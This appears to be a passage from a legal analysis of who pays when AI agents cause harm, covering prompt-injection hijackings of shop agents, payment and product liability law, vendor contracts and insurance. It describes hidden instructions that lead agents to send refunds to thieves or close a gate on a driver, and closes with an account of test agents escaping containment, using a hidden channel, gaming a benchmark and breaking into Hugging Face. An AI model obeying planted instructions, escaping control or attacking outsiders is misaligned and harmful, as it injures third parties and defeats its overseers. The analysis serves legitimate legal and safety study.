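Providers can also reply that nobody yet knows how to eliminate prompt injection. A developer may train its model well, publish the remaining weakness and still have to pay for a theft someone else committed. That looks unfair, particularly if a small oversight leads to an enormous theft. Liability may also discourage companies from publishing how often attacks succeed, since plaintiffs can use the figures as evidence that the company foresaw the crime.

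This reply is convincing for the part of the risk that nobody can remove, but not for the rest. As Judge Musmanno pointed out, dissenting in the first *Dittman* appeal, a duty of care can be worth imposing even if it doesn't prevent all harm. A vendor that can't make the model immune to manipulation can still stop the payment tool from sending refunds to unknown accounts. If anything, knowing that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions makes it less reasonable to rely on the model alone.

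The difference also affects what a victim can prove. If the victim argues that the vendor should have installed a better filter, the vendor can reply that a determined attacker would have reworded the message until it got through. That reply fails if the missing precaution was a payment tool that rejects unknown accounts, because such a tool works whatever the message says. A victim therefore has a stronger case when it focuses on permissions and payment controls. Since the developer usually doesn't control either, it is harder to hold liable than the vendor.

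### The EU's rule on third parties

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes the question of superseding cause much less important. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The example in recital 55 is a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability.

Suppose the shop's agent controls the motorised gate of the collection yard, and the vendor approved the connection. An attacker hides an instruction in a delivery note that makes the agent close the gate on a driver. The driver breaks an arm and loses €40,000 in treatment costs and wages. If the agent was defective, the driver can recover all €40,000 from the vendor, which may then try to find the attacker.

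The driver could recover much less in the United States, even if the crime is not a superseding cause. In many states, a jury divides the fault in percentages and may assign a share to somebody who isn't in court. If it assigns 75% to the unknown attacker, and the state's law makes each party pay only its own share, the vendor pays a quarter of the loss. The Restatement (Third) recommends an exception under which a party that failed to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate harm also pays the criminal's share. Not every state follows it, and without it, a company whose only job was to keep the attacker out pays less the worse the attacker's conduct was.

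The European rule still requires a defect, and a successful attack does not prove one. Courts must take account of safety-related cybersecurity requirements, and under recital 32 a vulnerability can itself make a product defective. In the gate case, a vendor could not successfully argue that no model resists every planted instruction and the public can't expect one to, because people expect a motorised gate to stop when somebody is in the way, whoever told it to close. A sensor independent of the agent would have stopped it.

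The development risk defence is unlikely to help the vendor either, because researchers discovered this weakness years ago. The defence does not cover defects that are well known but hard to fix.

For most attacks on agents, though, victims cannot claim compensation under the directive, because it does not cover leaked data, companies' losses or purely financial losses. If the same hidden instruction had emptied the shop's account instead of closing the gate, Article 13 would be irrelevant.

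### Who can claim against whom

The best defendant depends on how the attacker got the agent to act.

| What happened | Who usually loses | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody gave the agent false facts, and it acted within its authority | The deploying business | Against the person who lied |
| Somebody planted instructions that replaced the business's own | The deploying business, and people whose data leaked | The business against the vendor, and those people against the business |
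| The user lied about the purpose of a task | Outsiders | Against the user, then against the provider that failed to check |
| The business gave the agent needless access or ignored updates | Customers and outsiders | Against the business |

When an agent acts on false facts, the vendor usually has a good defense against liability. In the case of the cracked table, the shop chose to pay such claims without inspecting anything. The vendor's defense is weaker if it promised to detect fake pictures or if the lie harms an outsider. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an agent falsely accused a fictional man of planning violence. If he had been real, he could have sued the agent's owner as well as the liar, because the owner's agent sent the accusation. He would also have had a case against a vendor whose software accepted a display name as proof of identity.

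When planted instructions hijack the agent, the vendor's position is much weaker. The shop never wanted its agent to obey strangers, and the vendor decided how the agent separates strangers' text from its instructions. A contract claim is the shop's best option because it can cover purely financial loss, though a liability cap may limit the amount. If the attacker hijacked the agent through an add-on, the shop may also have a claim against whoever distributed the add-on.

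A user who deceives an agent has no good claim against the provider, but someone harmed by the agent's actions might. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025, the attackers posed as security testers. A company they broke into could argue that Anthropic should have asked for proof that the company had agreed to be tested. Anthropic could reply that many honest professionals need the same help, that the attackers deliberately divided the work into harmless-looking tasks, and that it acted once it noticed the pattern. *Dittman* supports the argument that Anthropic owed the victim a duty of care, but does not settle whether Anthropic's checks were reasonable. A provider that keeps serving a user after its own monitoring flags them would be far easier to sue.

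A deploying business can make an attack worse by giving its agent access it doesn't need. If the furniture shop's agent could read the payroll because nobody had restricted its account, an employee whose salary details leaked would have a strong claim against the shop, on facts close to those in *Dittman*. The vendor could fairly say that it had offered narrower permissions, but that defense would be weaker if full access was the default and the narrower setting was hard to find.

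Suppose the shop runs the gate agent on its own computer and never installs a security update that the vendor supplied. Under recital 51 of the EU directive, a manufacturer is not responsible for a missing update if the product's owner failed to install it. But this protects the vendor only from liability for defects that arose after it supplied the agent. If the agent was already defective when the vendor released it, the shop's neglect counts as a third party's omission, and the vendor still owes the injured driver full compensation. The vendor could then try to recover part of the money from the shop. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person ignored the update, for example someone who runs an assistant at home.

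### How payment law treats a tricked customer

Payment law has dealt with deceived customers for much longer than AI law has. It generally requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, but not payments the customer authorised, even if a criminal tricked the customer into authorising them.

The British case of Fiona Philipp shows how strict this can be. In 2018, a fraudster claiming to work for the Financial Conduct Authority persuaded her and her husband that their savings were in danger. She went to her Barclays branch twice and ordered payments of £400,000 and £300,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The bank telephoned her before each payment, and she confirmed it. A police officer had already warned the couple, but the fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate. Barclays later tried to recall the money but failed.

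In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Lord Leggatt (2023) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that a bank must promptly carry out a payment its customer has authorised, and need not consider whether the payment is wise. Mrs Philipp also argued that her instructions were invalid because they didn't reflect her true intention. As DLA Piper (2023) notes, that argument failed too, because she had still given the instructions, even though the fraud was why she gave them.

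The judgment treats orders from a dishonest human agent differently. In Lord Leggatt's view, no sane person authorises an agent to rob them, so an agent who gives a payment order to defraud the customer has no actual authority. The bank can usually still rely on apparent authority, because the customer told it to accept the agent's orders. But if the circumstances would make a reasonable banker suspicious, the bank has to check with the customer, and it bears the loss if it doesn't.

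An AI agent fits neither description well. If a court treats it as only an instrument, its payment order is the customer's own, as Mrs Philipp's was, and the bank owes nothing. If a court treats it like a human agent, it probably has no actual authority to pay a thief who controls it. The bank would still avoid liability until something looked wrong, such as hundreds of equal payments to a new account in the middle of the night. The second approach is better because it gives the bank a reason to look for such patterns.

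### Did the customer authorise a tricked agent's payment?

Consumers face the same problem under American law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a bank transfer as unauthorised if "a person other than the consumer" initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it, and the current rules repeat this definition. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or other means of access within two business days of learning of the loss or theft loses at most $50.

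This protection doesn't apply if a consumer gives someone access to her account and that person exceeds the authority she gave. She is then fully liable until she tells the bank to stop accepting the person's transfers. The official commentary in the Code of Federal Regulations, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, gives relatives and co-workers as examples. It also treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained access from her through fraud or robbery.

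Suppose a consumer gives a shopping agent her bank login to buy groceries, and a hidden instruction on a recipe website makes it send $400 to a stranger. If the agent is treated like a relative who was given the login and exceeded her permission, she loses the $400. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) leans this way, describing a transfer as presumptively authorised once the consumer has given an agent her credentials, even if the agent goes beyond what she intended. If the attacker is instead treated as having obtained access through fraud, she should lose at most $50.

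The second reading seems better for a hijacking. Software is not a person, so the person who initiated the transfer must be either the consumer or the attacker, and the consumer knew nothing about it. The argument doesn't work if the agent was merely deceived. If a fake grocery website takes $400 from her and delivers nothing, the agent made the kind of payment she wanted, and she authorised it as much as Mrs Philipp authorised hers.

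No American court appears to have settled the point, and the industry is divided. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) asks what happens if someone compromises an agent, but leaves the question open. A witness quoted in the Bank Policy Institute's *AI Agents Raise New Questions Around Liability and Consumer* told members of Congress that regulators should consider who is responsible when an agent makes a payment it had no authority to make. *New Reg E Liability* (2026), from the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that banks may unwittingly bear the cost of agents' mistakes. Consumers benefit from a rule that the bank must prove a transfer was authorised, which it may be unable to do if the agent's logs are missing or unclear.

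For credit cards, by contrast, a payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin points out that this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the cardholder can dispute a purchase if the seller didn't deliver as agreed, so she may recover the money she paid to the fake grocery website. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the card networks also promise that cardholders will not have to pay for unauthorised transactions. Newer payment systems, including some that use cryptocurrency, may offer neither protection, and an agent told to find the cheapest way to pay might choose one of them.

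EU law also makes banks refund unauthorised payments, and a new Payment Services Regulation will go further. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a transaction will count as unauthorised if a fraudster "initiates or changes" it, and the payment company will have to cover the full amount. If a planted instruction makes an agent pay a stranger, the fraudster could reasonably be said to have initiated the payment. This probably would not extend to an agent deceived by a false photograph, because the agent still decides to pay, though on the basis of false facts. The regulation does not apply yet. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expected it to be published in the second half of 2026, with compliance in the first half of 2028.

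Lawmakers have also begun to require compensation for people who were tricked into authorising a payment. Lord Leggatt described this as a choice for Parliament. A British scheme that started in October 2024 makes banks reimburse many such victims, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. It covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, but not international payments like Mrs Philipp's. Under the EU agreement, a bank must refund a customer tricked by a fraudster posing as the bank's employee. An online platform that knew of the fraudulent content and left it online must repay the bank.

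The platform rule would work well if applied to agent vendors, because a vendor that learns of a malicious email and then lets the same text fool its agent at another shop has much less excuse the second time. Lawmakers should not copy payment law's heavy reliance on consent, which is hard to identify once a person has given an agent a general task and left it unsupervised.

### Five hundred refunds in one night

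At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the furniture shop receives a complaint about a chair. The sender has added white text on a white background, claiming that the manufacturer has recalled the shop's last 500 orders and instructing the agent to refund €180 on each to a "recall account" and send the customers' names and addresses to a "recall coordinator". The agent does both that morning. Every refund is below the €200 limit, so the payment tool accepts them all. The shop loses €90,000, and the account is empty by Monday.

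The shop's best claim is against the vendor for breach of contract. The payment tool checked each refund but not the total, and it sent money to an account no customer had ever paid from. The agent could also open 500 orders unrelated to the person complaining. A daily limit of €3,000 would have stopped the agent after 16 refunds, and a rule that refunds go back to the original card would have blocked the first refund.

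Such controls cost little compared with the risk. Suppose building them into the agent costs the vendor €60,000 a year for all 400 of its shops, and without them each shop has a 1% yearly chance of such a theft. The vendor should then expect four thefts a year, worth €360,000 in total, so under the Hand formula it should build them in. If the vendor offered a daily limit and the shop switched it off because it slowed refunds, the shop would bear much or all of the loss.

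The shop can also ask its payment company for the money. The company will reply that the orders came from the shop's own system with the right credentials. The shop can answer that a thief initiated them, and that nobody could mistake 500 equal payments to one new account for ordinary refunds. Under current law, the company probably has the stronger case on the first few payments, but the shop has the stronger case on the last few hundred. As a business, the shop may also have less protection under its contract than a consumer would. It is unlikely to recover its money from the model developer, with which it has no contract.

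Most of the 500 customers have lost no money, because they were not due a refund. If 20 were due one, the shop still owes them the money, because paying a thief does not settle its debt to them.

Their claims over the leaked addresses are first against the shop. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, the shop must protect customers' data with appropriate security and compensate people harmed by a breach of the law. The EU's Court of Justice considered a defence similar to UPMC's in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), after hackers had taken data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate and could not escape liability merely because criminals had taken the data.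 A person can be compensated for fearing misuse of their data if they prove that the fear is real and well founded.

The sums per person are usually small. In a 2024 case about data taken from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that around €100 could be appropriate for a mere loss of control over data. At that rate, the shop would owe its 500 customers €50,000, more than half of what the thief took. A customer would have a larger claim if the thief used her address and order to pose as the shop and charged her a false €300 delivery fee. The vendor, which handles the data on the shop's behalf, is also liable to the customers if it breached its own security duties under the GDPR. If both are responsible, a customer can claim the full amount from either.

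The data protection authority can act without a customer complaint. The shop normally has to report the leak to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high. The authority can fine the shop up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for inadequate security, although a fine for a small shop would be far lower. It can also fine the vendor for its own failings. The thief's crime is not by itself a defence for either of them, and the authority will want to know why an agent answering one complaint could read 500 orders.

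The shop has 72 hours after discovering the leak to report it. The vendor must tell the shop about any breach without undue delay, and the shop will need the vendor's logs to find out whose addresses the agent sent.

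## How is the loss shared between developer, vendor, business and user?

An injured outsider can often collect the whole loss from one of the responsible companies, which must then recover the other companies' shares from them. Contracts between the companies largely determine how they split the loss, but rarely affect the outsider's claim. Under the big model developers' standard terms, the customer is responsible for what an agent does, and the developer covers customers against copyright and similar claims but little else. The developer's liability for most other losses is capped at one year's fees. A business can therefore bear most of a loss that its vendor caused.

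### First the victim, then the companies

Suppose a court values the losses of the neighbour under the wardrobe at €90,000. It assigns 50% of the fault to the vendor, whose agent never passed safety complaints to a person, 30% to the shop, which never looked at them, and 20% to the developer, which ignored reports of dangerous advice. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect all €90,000 from the shop. The shop then has a claim for contribution, which lets a party that paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. The shop can therefore claim €45,000 from the vendor and €18,000 from the developer.

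Other legal systems make each company pay only its own share, so the neighbour has to pursue all three. In California, careless defendants are generally jointly liable for economic losses such as hospital bills, but each pays only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering.

The choice of rule matters most when one company has no money.

| Situation | Vendor pays | Shop pays | Developer pays | Neighbour goes without |
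|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | €45,000 | €27,000 | €18,000 | €0 |
| Vendor is bankrupt, joint and several liability | €0 | €54,000 | €36,000 | €0 |
| Vendor is bankrupt, each pays its own share | €0 | €27,000 | €18,000 | €45,000 |

In the middle row, the shop and the developer split the missing €45,000 in proportion to their fault. This is hard on the shop, which pays 60% of the loss for 30% of the fault. But the last row seems worse, because the shop chose the vendor and could have checked its finances, whereas the neighbour was only visiting.

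Under comparative fault, a court also counts the victim's own carelessness. If the neighbour leaned on the wardrobe after someone had warned him, and the court puts 10% of the fault on him, his compensation falls by €9,000. In many American states, a victim who bears more than half of the fault gets nothing, and in a few, a victim who was careless at all gets nothing. The customer who owned the wardrobe might also bear some of the fault, since she knew that it wobbled, though she can reply that the shop's agent had told her how to fix it.

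The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of the same defective product jointly and severally liable. It mostly leaves national law to decide how they divide the loss among themselves, with an exception for small software companies. If a small company supplied a defective software component and the vendor had agreed by contract not to recover money from it, the vendor must bear that company's share. The injured person can still claim against the small company.

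### Who could have avoided the loss most cheaply?

A court that divides fault in percentages needs some basis for the numbers. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the loss on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. This gives that party a reason to take the precaution, and nobody wastes money on a more expensive one.

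Under the Hand formula, a company is at fault if it skipped a precaution that was worth its cost, and several companies can be at fault at once. In the earlier wardrobe calculation, both the shop and the vendor were. Calabresi's idea is to place the loss on the one that could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Reading complaints about unstable furniture would cost the shop €500 a year, while forwarding them automatically would cost the vendor €60,000 for 400 shops, or €150 per shop, so the loss falls on the vendor. If the agent leaks the payroll because the shop gave it access to every folder, the loss falls on the shop, which could have removed that access in five minutes.

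The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit asks much the same question about agents, namely which person or company was best placed to prevent the harm. Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy the models may deserve a share. That view is persuasive for faults that appear in every agent built on a model, such as a tendency to lie to suppliers, but less so for a missing daily limit on refunds, which the lab can't see and the vendor can fix in an afternoon.

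Putting the whole loss on the cheapest avoider can make the other parties less careful. A shop that knows the vendor will pay for everything may stop reading its reports. Dividing the loss keeps both of them careful, which is a reason to use Calabresi's test to set each party's share rather than to choose one party to bear the whole loss.

In practice, a business such as a furniture shop accepts standard terms by clicking "I agree", without negotiating them. If the companies did bargain, in theory they would assign each loss to whichever of them could avoid it most cheaply, because that would lower their total cost.

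### What the standard contracts provide

The shop has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the model developer. A business that buys an agent directly from OpenAI or Anthropic deals with one company that is both vendor and developer.

The developers' terms make the customer responsible for an agent's actions. Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, covers "dots and related agentic features". Customers decide what access and authority to give these features and are "responsible for actions they take". Customers must also provide suitable oversight and are responsible for purchases made on their behalf. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where a person should review the output. xAI's enterprise terms make customers responsible for any action they or their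 permitted users take in their accounts.

Warranties, the promises about quality that a buyer can enforce, are limited. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate or error-free. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promises that the services will match their documentation in all material respects. That helps a buyer only if the documentation describes something useful, such as a payment tool enforcing the limits a customer sets.

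Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend business customers against claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property. This protects a shop whose agent writes a product description that copies a rival's. It doesn't cover the injury to the neighbour's leg, the refused refunds, the leaked addresses or a false accusation sent to a contact list. Even copyright claims can fall outside it. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining its service with technology it didn't provide, and agents are designed to combine a model with other companies' tools. OpenAI gives no indemnity for beta features, and new agent features are often released in beta first.

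Customers also indemnify developers. Under the May 2025 agreement, customers must cover third-party claims related to their own applications. If the neighbour sued OpenAI over an agent that a vendor had built on its model, the vendor might have to pay OpenAI's lawyers and any damages. Anthropic requires customers to cover only claims related to their inputs and data or to use that breaks certain rules. Both companies exempt indemnities from the cap on liability, so a vendor can owe the developer far more than the developer could owe the vendor for a faulty model.

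OpenAI and Anthropic both cap their liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI lifts the cap for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and wilful misconduct, while Anthropic's only stated exception is for indemnities. Anthropic also excludes entire categories of loss, including lost profits and lost data, so a company in PocketOS's position might recover nothing for a deleted database, however high its fees were.

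Such clauses are normal in the software industry. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* lists caps in the terms of 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks. In March 2025, the contract-rating company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre reported that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims and 17% warranted that the product would match its documentation. The two counts cover AI and online services generally, not agents specifically, and don't show what large customers negotiate in private.

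Some caps are much lower. Under OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, a shop that supplies its catalogue so that shoppers can find its products agrees to limit OpenAI's total liability to it to $1,000.

### A €90,000 loss under a €24,000 cap

Suppose the shop pays its vendor €2,000 a month, and their contract has a cap like Anthropic's. The shop loses €90,000 in the night of fraudulent refunds, entirely through the vendor's fault. It can recover €24,000 and bears the other €66,000. If the theft happens after three months of service, the shop has paid €6,000 in fees, so it bears €84,000 of the loss. New customers therefore have the least protection during the period when nobody yet knows how the agent behaves in their business.

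The cap also weakens the vendor's reason to prevent thefts. In the earlier example, better payment controls would cost the vendor €60,000 a year and prevent four thefts totalling €360,000. With the cap, those four thefts cost the vendor at most €96,000, so the controls still save it money. But if each shop paid only €12,000 a year, the vendor would owe at most €48,000 and would save money by leaving the fault in place.

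One malicious email might also work in many shops at once. If 40 shops each lose €90,000, the total is €3.6 million, of which the vendor owes €960,000 and the shops bear €2.64 million. Suppose the vendor pays the developer €300,000 a year for the model. The vendor could recover at most €300,000 from the developer for all 40 shops together, and only if it proved that the developer had broken a promise, which is difficult when the service comes "as is".

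A cap can make the outcome depend on whom the victim sues. If the neighbour collects his €90,000 from the shop, the shop may recover only €24,000 of the vendor's €45,000 share if the cap's wording covers contribution claims, as Anthropic's probably does. The shop then bears €48,000 instead of €27,000. If he sues the vendor first, the vendor bears its full €45,000, because no contract limits what it owes him. A shop should therefore ask in advance for an indemnity against injury claims that sits outside the cap and, if sued, try to bring the vendor into the lawsuit early.

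Frankfurt Kurnit expects many of the first big disputes over agents to be between businesses and their vendors, and expects vendors to make human oversight a condition of the contract. A shop that agreed to review every refund but never did would then itself have broken the contract, and might not recover even the €24,000.

### When the law overrides a cap

Consumers have the best protection. In the EU, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against her, and British law has a similar rule. ConductAtlas notes that British consumers also keep their rights under the Consumer Rights Act when a company performs a service without reasonable care and skill.

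*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's early agent Operator spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs in the United States in February 2025. Fowler had logged the agent into his grocery account but had never approved a purchase, and an OpenAI safeguard should have made it ask first. Today's service terms would make him responsible for transactions made on his behalf, though a court could still find that an agent which skips a promised confirmation isn't the service he signed up for. Anthropic's consumer terms, as ConductAtlas recorded them in May 2026, go further and require users to indemnify the company against claims over "the Actions", which apparently means what Claude does for them. A European court might well refuse to enforce that against a consumer who had made an ordinary request, such as booking a gym class.

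Businesses get less help, and how much varies by country. English law never lets a company exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and most other limits in standard terms have to be reasonable. German law is stricter. Standard terms there can't limit liability for gross negligence, even between businesses. If a company breaches a contract's essential duties, its standard terms must still allow the customer compensation for typical, foreseeable damage. A shop could argue that a €24,000 cap is invalid because a €90,000 theft is foreseeable when an agent has access to payments.

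But the contract usually also specifies which law governs it. Anthropic's terms apply Irish law to business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and California law to everyone else. A German vendor that accepts these terms generally can't rely on the German rules against Anthropic, but its own customers in Germany may be able to rely on those rules against the vendor. If they can, the vendor would be liable to them without limit and have almost no claim against Anthropic.

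California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, but that companies may still limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract. In 2007, the court found releases from future gross negligence generally unenforceable, which suggests that a very low cap might also fail, though the ruling doesn't settle the point. A vendor that merely tested too little would probably keep its cap, but one that knew someone had used the same email to steal from another shop the week before, and changed nothing, would risk losing it.

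### Suing the vendor as the employer's agent

A contract between the vendor and the business can't stop an outsider from suing the vendor, but the outsider still needs a legal ground. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants found one in the wording of employment law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

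Federal law prohibits discrimination by employers, and its definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one. "Agent" here has its ordinary legal meaning of a party that acts for someone else, and the alleged agent is the company Workday, not its software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to continue because Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday a task they used to do themselves, rejecting applicants. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, where the spreadsheet's maker decides nothing. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

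The case is far from a verdict. In May 2025, the judge provisionally let older applicants join a nationwide age discrimination claim. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the standard at this stage is low and that courts examine the claim more closely once both sides have exchanged evidence. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed, as well as a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Workday denies discriminating and says its tools don't make hiring decisions.

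On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse a wider class action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of these people. Workday also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, the applicants will struggle to prove that the software harmed them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that Workday discriminated or that it was in fact the employers' agent.

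Chang thinks the theory will survive the federal employment agency's withdrawal of its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025, because the theory rests on the text of the statute. California wrote a similar definition of "agent" into its employment regulations in October 2025. Chang also counts the plaintiffs' own complaint as evidence that the theory is sound, but this is weak support because plaintiffs' lawyers adopt theories that help their clients.

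The hardest cases concern software that only recommends. In Chang's view, the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendation, but not if they treat it as one opinion among several. A vendor's liability would then depend on how carefully its customers' staff consider the recommendations. That gives vendors another reason to require human review in their contracts, and gives plaintiffs a reason to ask whether the review took place.

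If the furniture shop used such a tool to hire a salesperson, a rejected applicant could sue both the shop and the vendor, who would then look to their contract to divide the cost. The neighbour could not recover anything this way, because the claim depends on a statute that mentions agents.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run the model. The vendor's only dealing with the developer may be accepting a licence, which usually disclaims all warranties and liability. The shop and the neighbour haven't accepted a licence at all. Axios raises the case of a company harmed by another firm's agent that runs on a cloud-hosted open model, and leaves open which party should pay.

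Most of the loss will probably stay with the vendor. Chang argues that the developer of an open model is nobody's agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it. The EU Product Liability Directive's exemption for non-commercial software may also protect the developer, but not the vendor. The neighbour can sue the developer for negligence, but would have to show that the developer should have foreseen this use. The developer will reply that a stranger chose the tools, wrote the instructions and perhaps removed the safeguards.

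Calabresi's test would divide the loss. Before release, only the developer could have tested the model and decided whether to publish it, so the developer would bear the cost of dangers it could have found cheaply at that stage. After release, the developer can't watch how people use the model or recall the copies. The vendor and the hosting company are then better placed to prevent harm, so the rest of the loss would fall on those who built on the model. A vendor that picks a free model saves on fees but gives up any realistic chance of passing a loss up to the developer. That chance may be small even with a paid model, given a service supplied "as is" and a liability cap of one year's fees.

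### Insurance

Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure somebody or damage property. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The law firm Fenwick says the new wording removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. If the shop's insurer had added this wording to the policy, the shop would probably have to pay the neighbour itself.

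Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers asking American state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. Nobody yet knows how many policies contain them, but a partner at Clyde & Co told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication.

General liability policies have usually not covered purely financial losses. Cyber, crime and professional liability policies may cover some of them, but insurers wrote many of these before agents existed. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* uses the example of PocketOS, where an agent deleted a database without any attack or malware. A cyber policy that pays only after a security breach might not cover such a loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper from the research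 organisation GovAI, finds that existing cover is not fit for purpose, because much of the risk from agents falls under policies that neither mention it nor price it in, while exclusions are spreading.

A few insurers sell cover made for AI, and Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* lists most of them. Munich Re, which began offering this cover in 2018, pays if a model falls below an agreed level of accuracy or produces discriminatory results. Armilla, which sells policies through the Lloyd's market in London, bases its decisions on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. AIUC, which also sells through Lloyd's, has written its own standard for agents. According to Fortune (2025), independent auditors try to make the agent leak data or act dangerously, and the premium is lower for a safer agent.

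Insurers therefore ask for evidence that many vendors don't have. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, which takes an actuary's view, Li attributes the difficulty to thin records of what an agent did and behaviour that varies between runs. An insurer could also face many claims at once. At a 1% yearly chance of a €90,000 theft, the average loss per shop is €900 a year, so a premium of €1,350 seems sufficient. All 400 shops together would pay €540,000 a year, but a single email that led to thefts at 40 of them would cost €3.6 million.

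Even when companies are insured, they may still dispute who pays. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, AIUC expects that after an accident, businesses will blame the developer, developers will reply that the customer set the agent up wrongly, and their insurers will dispute which policy should pay. AIUC profits from such worries, but the contracts described above make its prediction believable. Many policies also exclude liability that a company took on only by contract, so a vendor that promised to indemnify its developer should check whether its own insurer would cover that promise.

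If the vendor goes bankrupt without insurance, its indemnities are worth little, and the shop joins the other unsecured creditors. Where liability is joint and several, the neighbour can recover the vendor's share from the shop and the developer, as in the table above, but elsewhere he loses it. If the vendor is insured, some countries let the victim claim directly from the insurer. Britain has allowed this by statute since 1930, though the insurer can still rely on an exclusion. Neither the EU's Product Liability Directive nor its AI Act requires a vendor to carry insurance, and compulsory cover remains a proposal. A shop can ask for proof of insurance before it signs, and check the policy for the words "generative artificial intelligence".

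## What do the lawsuits over OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face test?

Both lawsuits test whether a company is responsible for a cyberattack that its agents carried out and nobody at the company ordered. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, has to show that OpenAI knowingly broke a computer-crime law, which will be difficult. California's attorney general seems to have an easier task, which is mainly to show that OpenAI's way of testing models endangered the public or that the company misled people about it. Neither case had produced a reported ruling by 5 December 2026.

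### The July attack

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack, and researchers had deliberately turned off the usual safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI meant to keep the agents in a closed environment without internet access. Nobody told them to attack anyone, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). Their task was to score as highly as possible on a hacking benchmark, and they inferred that Hugging Face probably held the answers.

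LASST took much of its chronology from OpenAI's own technical report and an independent one by METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI can therefore hardly dispute the main dates. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through an internal software tool, and on 26 June they took control of that tool. OpenAI switched it off on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 10 and 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, and in under 13 hours they went from initial access to administrator-level access across several of its systems. About 1,200 agents had been communicating through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

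On the way, the agents used a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken into four accounts on four services, according to Fortune (2026). When Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, it did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

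### One company, and nobody gave the order

This case is simple in one respect, because OpenAI was both the model developer and the deploying business. It trained the models, set the objective, granted the access and ran the test. There is no vendor to blame and no liability cap to interpret. Hugging Face was clearly an outsider, and nobody had deceived or hijacked the agents.

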